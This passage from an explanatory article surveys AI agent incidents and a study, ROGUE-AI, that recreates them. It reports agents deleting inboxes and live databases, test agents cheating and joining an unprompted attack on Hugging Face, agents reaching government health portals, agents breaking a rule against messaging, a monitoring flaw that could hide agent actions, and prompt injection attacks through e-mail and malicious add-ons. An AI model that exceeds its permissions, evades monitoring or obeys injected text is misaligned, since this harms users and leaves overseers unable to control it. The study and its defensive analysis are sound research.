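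The real inbox was larger, and as the run went on, the harness compacted the context and lost the instruction to only make suggestions. Weeks of practice on a small inbox would not reveal this problem if the context window never filled up. Yue's clear wording did not prevent the loss. If the harness had blocked deletions without her approval, the rule would have held regardless of what the model could still read.

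### When developers' own agents exceed their task

Lemkin and Yue had given their agents access to what the agents deleted. In several cases in 2026, developers' own agents reached systems outside their task.

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests in environments it meant to be isolated. Some agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on a shared board. Without being told to, 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to internal datasets and credentials.

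In September, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents reached three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

That same month, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it restricted internet access, had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

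OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

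### Rebuilding the accidents

Journalists rarely test the explanations they give for accidents. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University developed ROGUE-AI, a system for testing them. They collected 253 reported incidents and checked them against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records and found that two contradicted their sources. According to one headline, an agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, they recreated 96 in 108 separate tests.

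Nearly every test has at least two versions: an incident version, which contains the hazard blamed for the reported incident, and a control, which leaves it out. In the Replit test, for example, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo app during a code freeze. The app has software tests that an agent would normally run to check its repair. In the incident version, those tests recreate a table in the live database, which deletes 1,206 records, whereas in the control they use a temporary database. A program then checks whether the records still exist, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

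For a model M, a hazard H and a harm h, the effect of the hazard is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The "do" means that the researchers set the hazard themselves instead of comparing situations that happened to have it with situations that didn't. Wang and colleagues ran five models three times on each version:

| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm without it | Harm with the hazard, no attacker | Harm with the hazard, untrusted text |
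|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% |

The difference between the first two columns is strong evidence that the hazards caused the harm in these tests. In the tests' version of the Medicare case, the five models entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of the 30 control runs.

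Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 96 of the 108 tests, or 89%. They counted a test as reproduced if even one of its roughly 15 runs caused harm, so the 89% is not the share of runs that caused harm. If agents failed in 5% of runs, a test would still have a 54% chance of counting. In the main experiment, the five models reproduced only 57 of the tests. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23, and the last 16 needed changes, such as more turns or a product detail that the original report had left out. On 63 of the tests, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models.

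Results also varied in the tests based on the two accidents above. In the Replit test, the models wiped the live records in about half of the runs, but GPT-5.6 Luna never did so in 60 repeated runs. It also never deleted the inbox in 30 repeated runs of the test based on Yue's accident.

The researchers also tested Codex and Claude Code on ten of the tasks. Both agents caused harm in only one, but both did so every time. Files stored in Apple's iCloud can leave an empty placeholder on the computer. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, which destroyed the files. The test was based on a bug report from a Cowork user, and anyone who has used Cowork to tidy a folder could plausibly have run into the same problem.

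### Wrong targets and too much permission

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration. In 62 of these there was no attacker. Wang and colleagues had models sort them by the cause closest to the agent's decision:

| Cause | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a serious step for which a person would normally need approval or face a limit | 21 |
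| Goal overreach | It left the scope of its task | 10 |
| Disregarded instruction | It broke an explicit rule | 7 |
| Other | | 11 |

A second round of sorting gave the same cause for only 55 of the 72, so the order of the top two causes could easily change. The Replit accident, for example, could fit more than one cause, because the agent broke an explicit freeze, deleted the wrong data, and had access that it didn't need.

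The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by changing one thing at a time. They used the tests that each model had failed most often, so the rates are high by design. The ranges cover the five models:

| Change | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note naming the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note naming the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
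| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because some changes were possible only in certain tests. For example, researchers could repeat a rule only in tests that had one. Still, repeating the rule had little effect. A likely reason is that the agents didn't recognise that the rule applied. A code freeze forbids changes, but an agent that hasn't noticed where a test stores its data won't see running the test as a change.

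In 64 of 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a tool had already returned evidence that could have alerted the agent to the hazard. In all 164 runs, the agent acted without first naming the hazard, according to a model that read the transcripts. Agents in the study of 95 failed runs similarly ignored evidence.

Agents can break a rule even when it plainly applies. In a test based on the Hugging Face case, half of a group of agents couldn't finish their work because a key had gone to another agent. Of the 35 agents without a key whose configuration listed a shared message board, 11 posted requests on it. None of 70 did when the configuration listed a read-only site instead. After the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. That last run also included a sentence about scoring, so the rates don't show whether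 the rule had any effect.

Repeating a rule sometimes helps. When the researchers went back to the first harmful step in 208 runs and had the model choose again, repeating the rule at least halved the harm in 32 of them.

The note with the hazard and its consequence worked best on average, but only someone who knows about the hazard can write it. A user who knew that the tests would erase the live database would not let the agent run them. The note is more practical for toolmakers, since one warning in a tool's output can reach every agent that uses it.

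Limits outside the model avoid that problem. The five models caused harm in 2% to 5% of runs when their tools were restricted, for example with narrower credentials or spending caps. They caused none in 135 runs when a simulated user had to approve actions. However, the simulated user approved only what the task required, no matter how often it was asked, whereas experienced users of Claude Code often switch to automatic approval. Approval can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with approvals, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence, although the other four models completed a larger share with approvals.

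The median run in ROGUE-AI lasted 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model, so the tests reproduce the dangerous moment much better than the long run that led to it. Of the 12 tests that no model reproduced, seven concerned destructive actions or cloud computing, for which the published reports contained little of the preceding conversation. In Yue's case, the failure came entirely from what went wrong earlier in the run.

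### Instructions hidden in other people's text

*Prompt injection* happens when an agent follows instructions in text that someone other than its user wrote, such as a web page or an email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, defines the result as an attacker's text redirecting the agent's objective, decisions or actions. The harness puts this text in the same context window as the user's request, so the model has to distinguish instructions it should follow from information, and it can get this wrong.

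The subscriptions task requires the agent to read years of e-mail from strangers. One of those messages could contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the user's receipts to another address. A person would find this odd and ignore it. A chatbot that only summarised the message might produce a strange summary, but an agent with permission to send e-mail could forward the receipts. An attacker can therefore gain more by misleading an agent that can read and do more on its own.

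Researchers used prompt injection in 76 of 89 attacks they demonstrated on products, but it was used in only two of 72 documented incidents that caused real harm. Current models also resist many known attacks. In 12 tests that recreated published attacks, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs.

This is only limited reassurance, because developers have had time to train their models against published attacks and a real attacker can write a new one. Victims may also be less likely to notice a stolen document than a deleted database. When Wang and colleagues changed the form of a harmful action to get around tool restrictions, harm occurred in 10% to 43% of runs, depending on the model.

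Malicious add-ons were more dangerous than malicious text. In tests where the user had installed a harmful tool or skill, or one that changed after approval, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of runs. These attacks are harder to recognise because an agent has good reason to follow the setup instructions of software its user asked for.

### Why cases don't give a rate

None of the catalogues counts the total number of runs, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents cause harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and METR adds more as it finds them.

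The number of reported cases can grow without agents becoming more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, a yearly rate about 2.6 times as high. If people used agents five times as much in 2026, the risk per run would have fallen by nearly half. Journalists may also have become more interested in such stories, or less interested once they were no longer new.

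The mix of cases depends on what a catalogue includes. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 86% of incidents with real harm involved no attacker. The share falls to 45% across all eligible incidents because these include researchers' demonstrations. Companies are also hard to compare. The collection contains 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 involving OpenAI's and 22 involving Google's. Wang and colleagues think these numbers probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations, which makes companies that publish investigations of their own agents look worse than those that don't.

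Reports of success are just as selective. Sumner didn't expect the port of Bun to work when he started, and if he had given up after a week, he would have had much less reason to write about it. Nobody knows how many other teams have tried something similar and gone back to their old code without reporting it.
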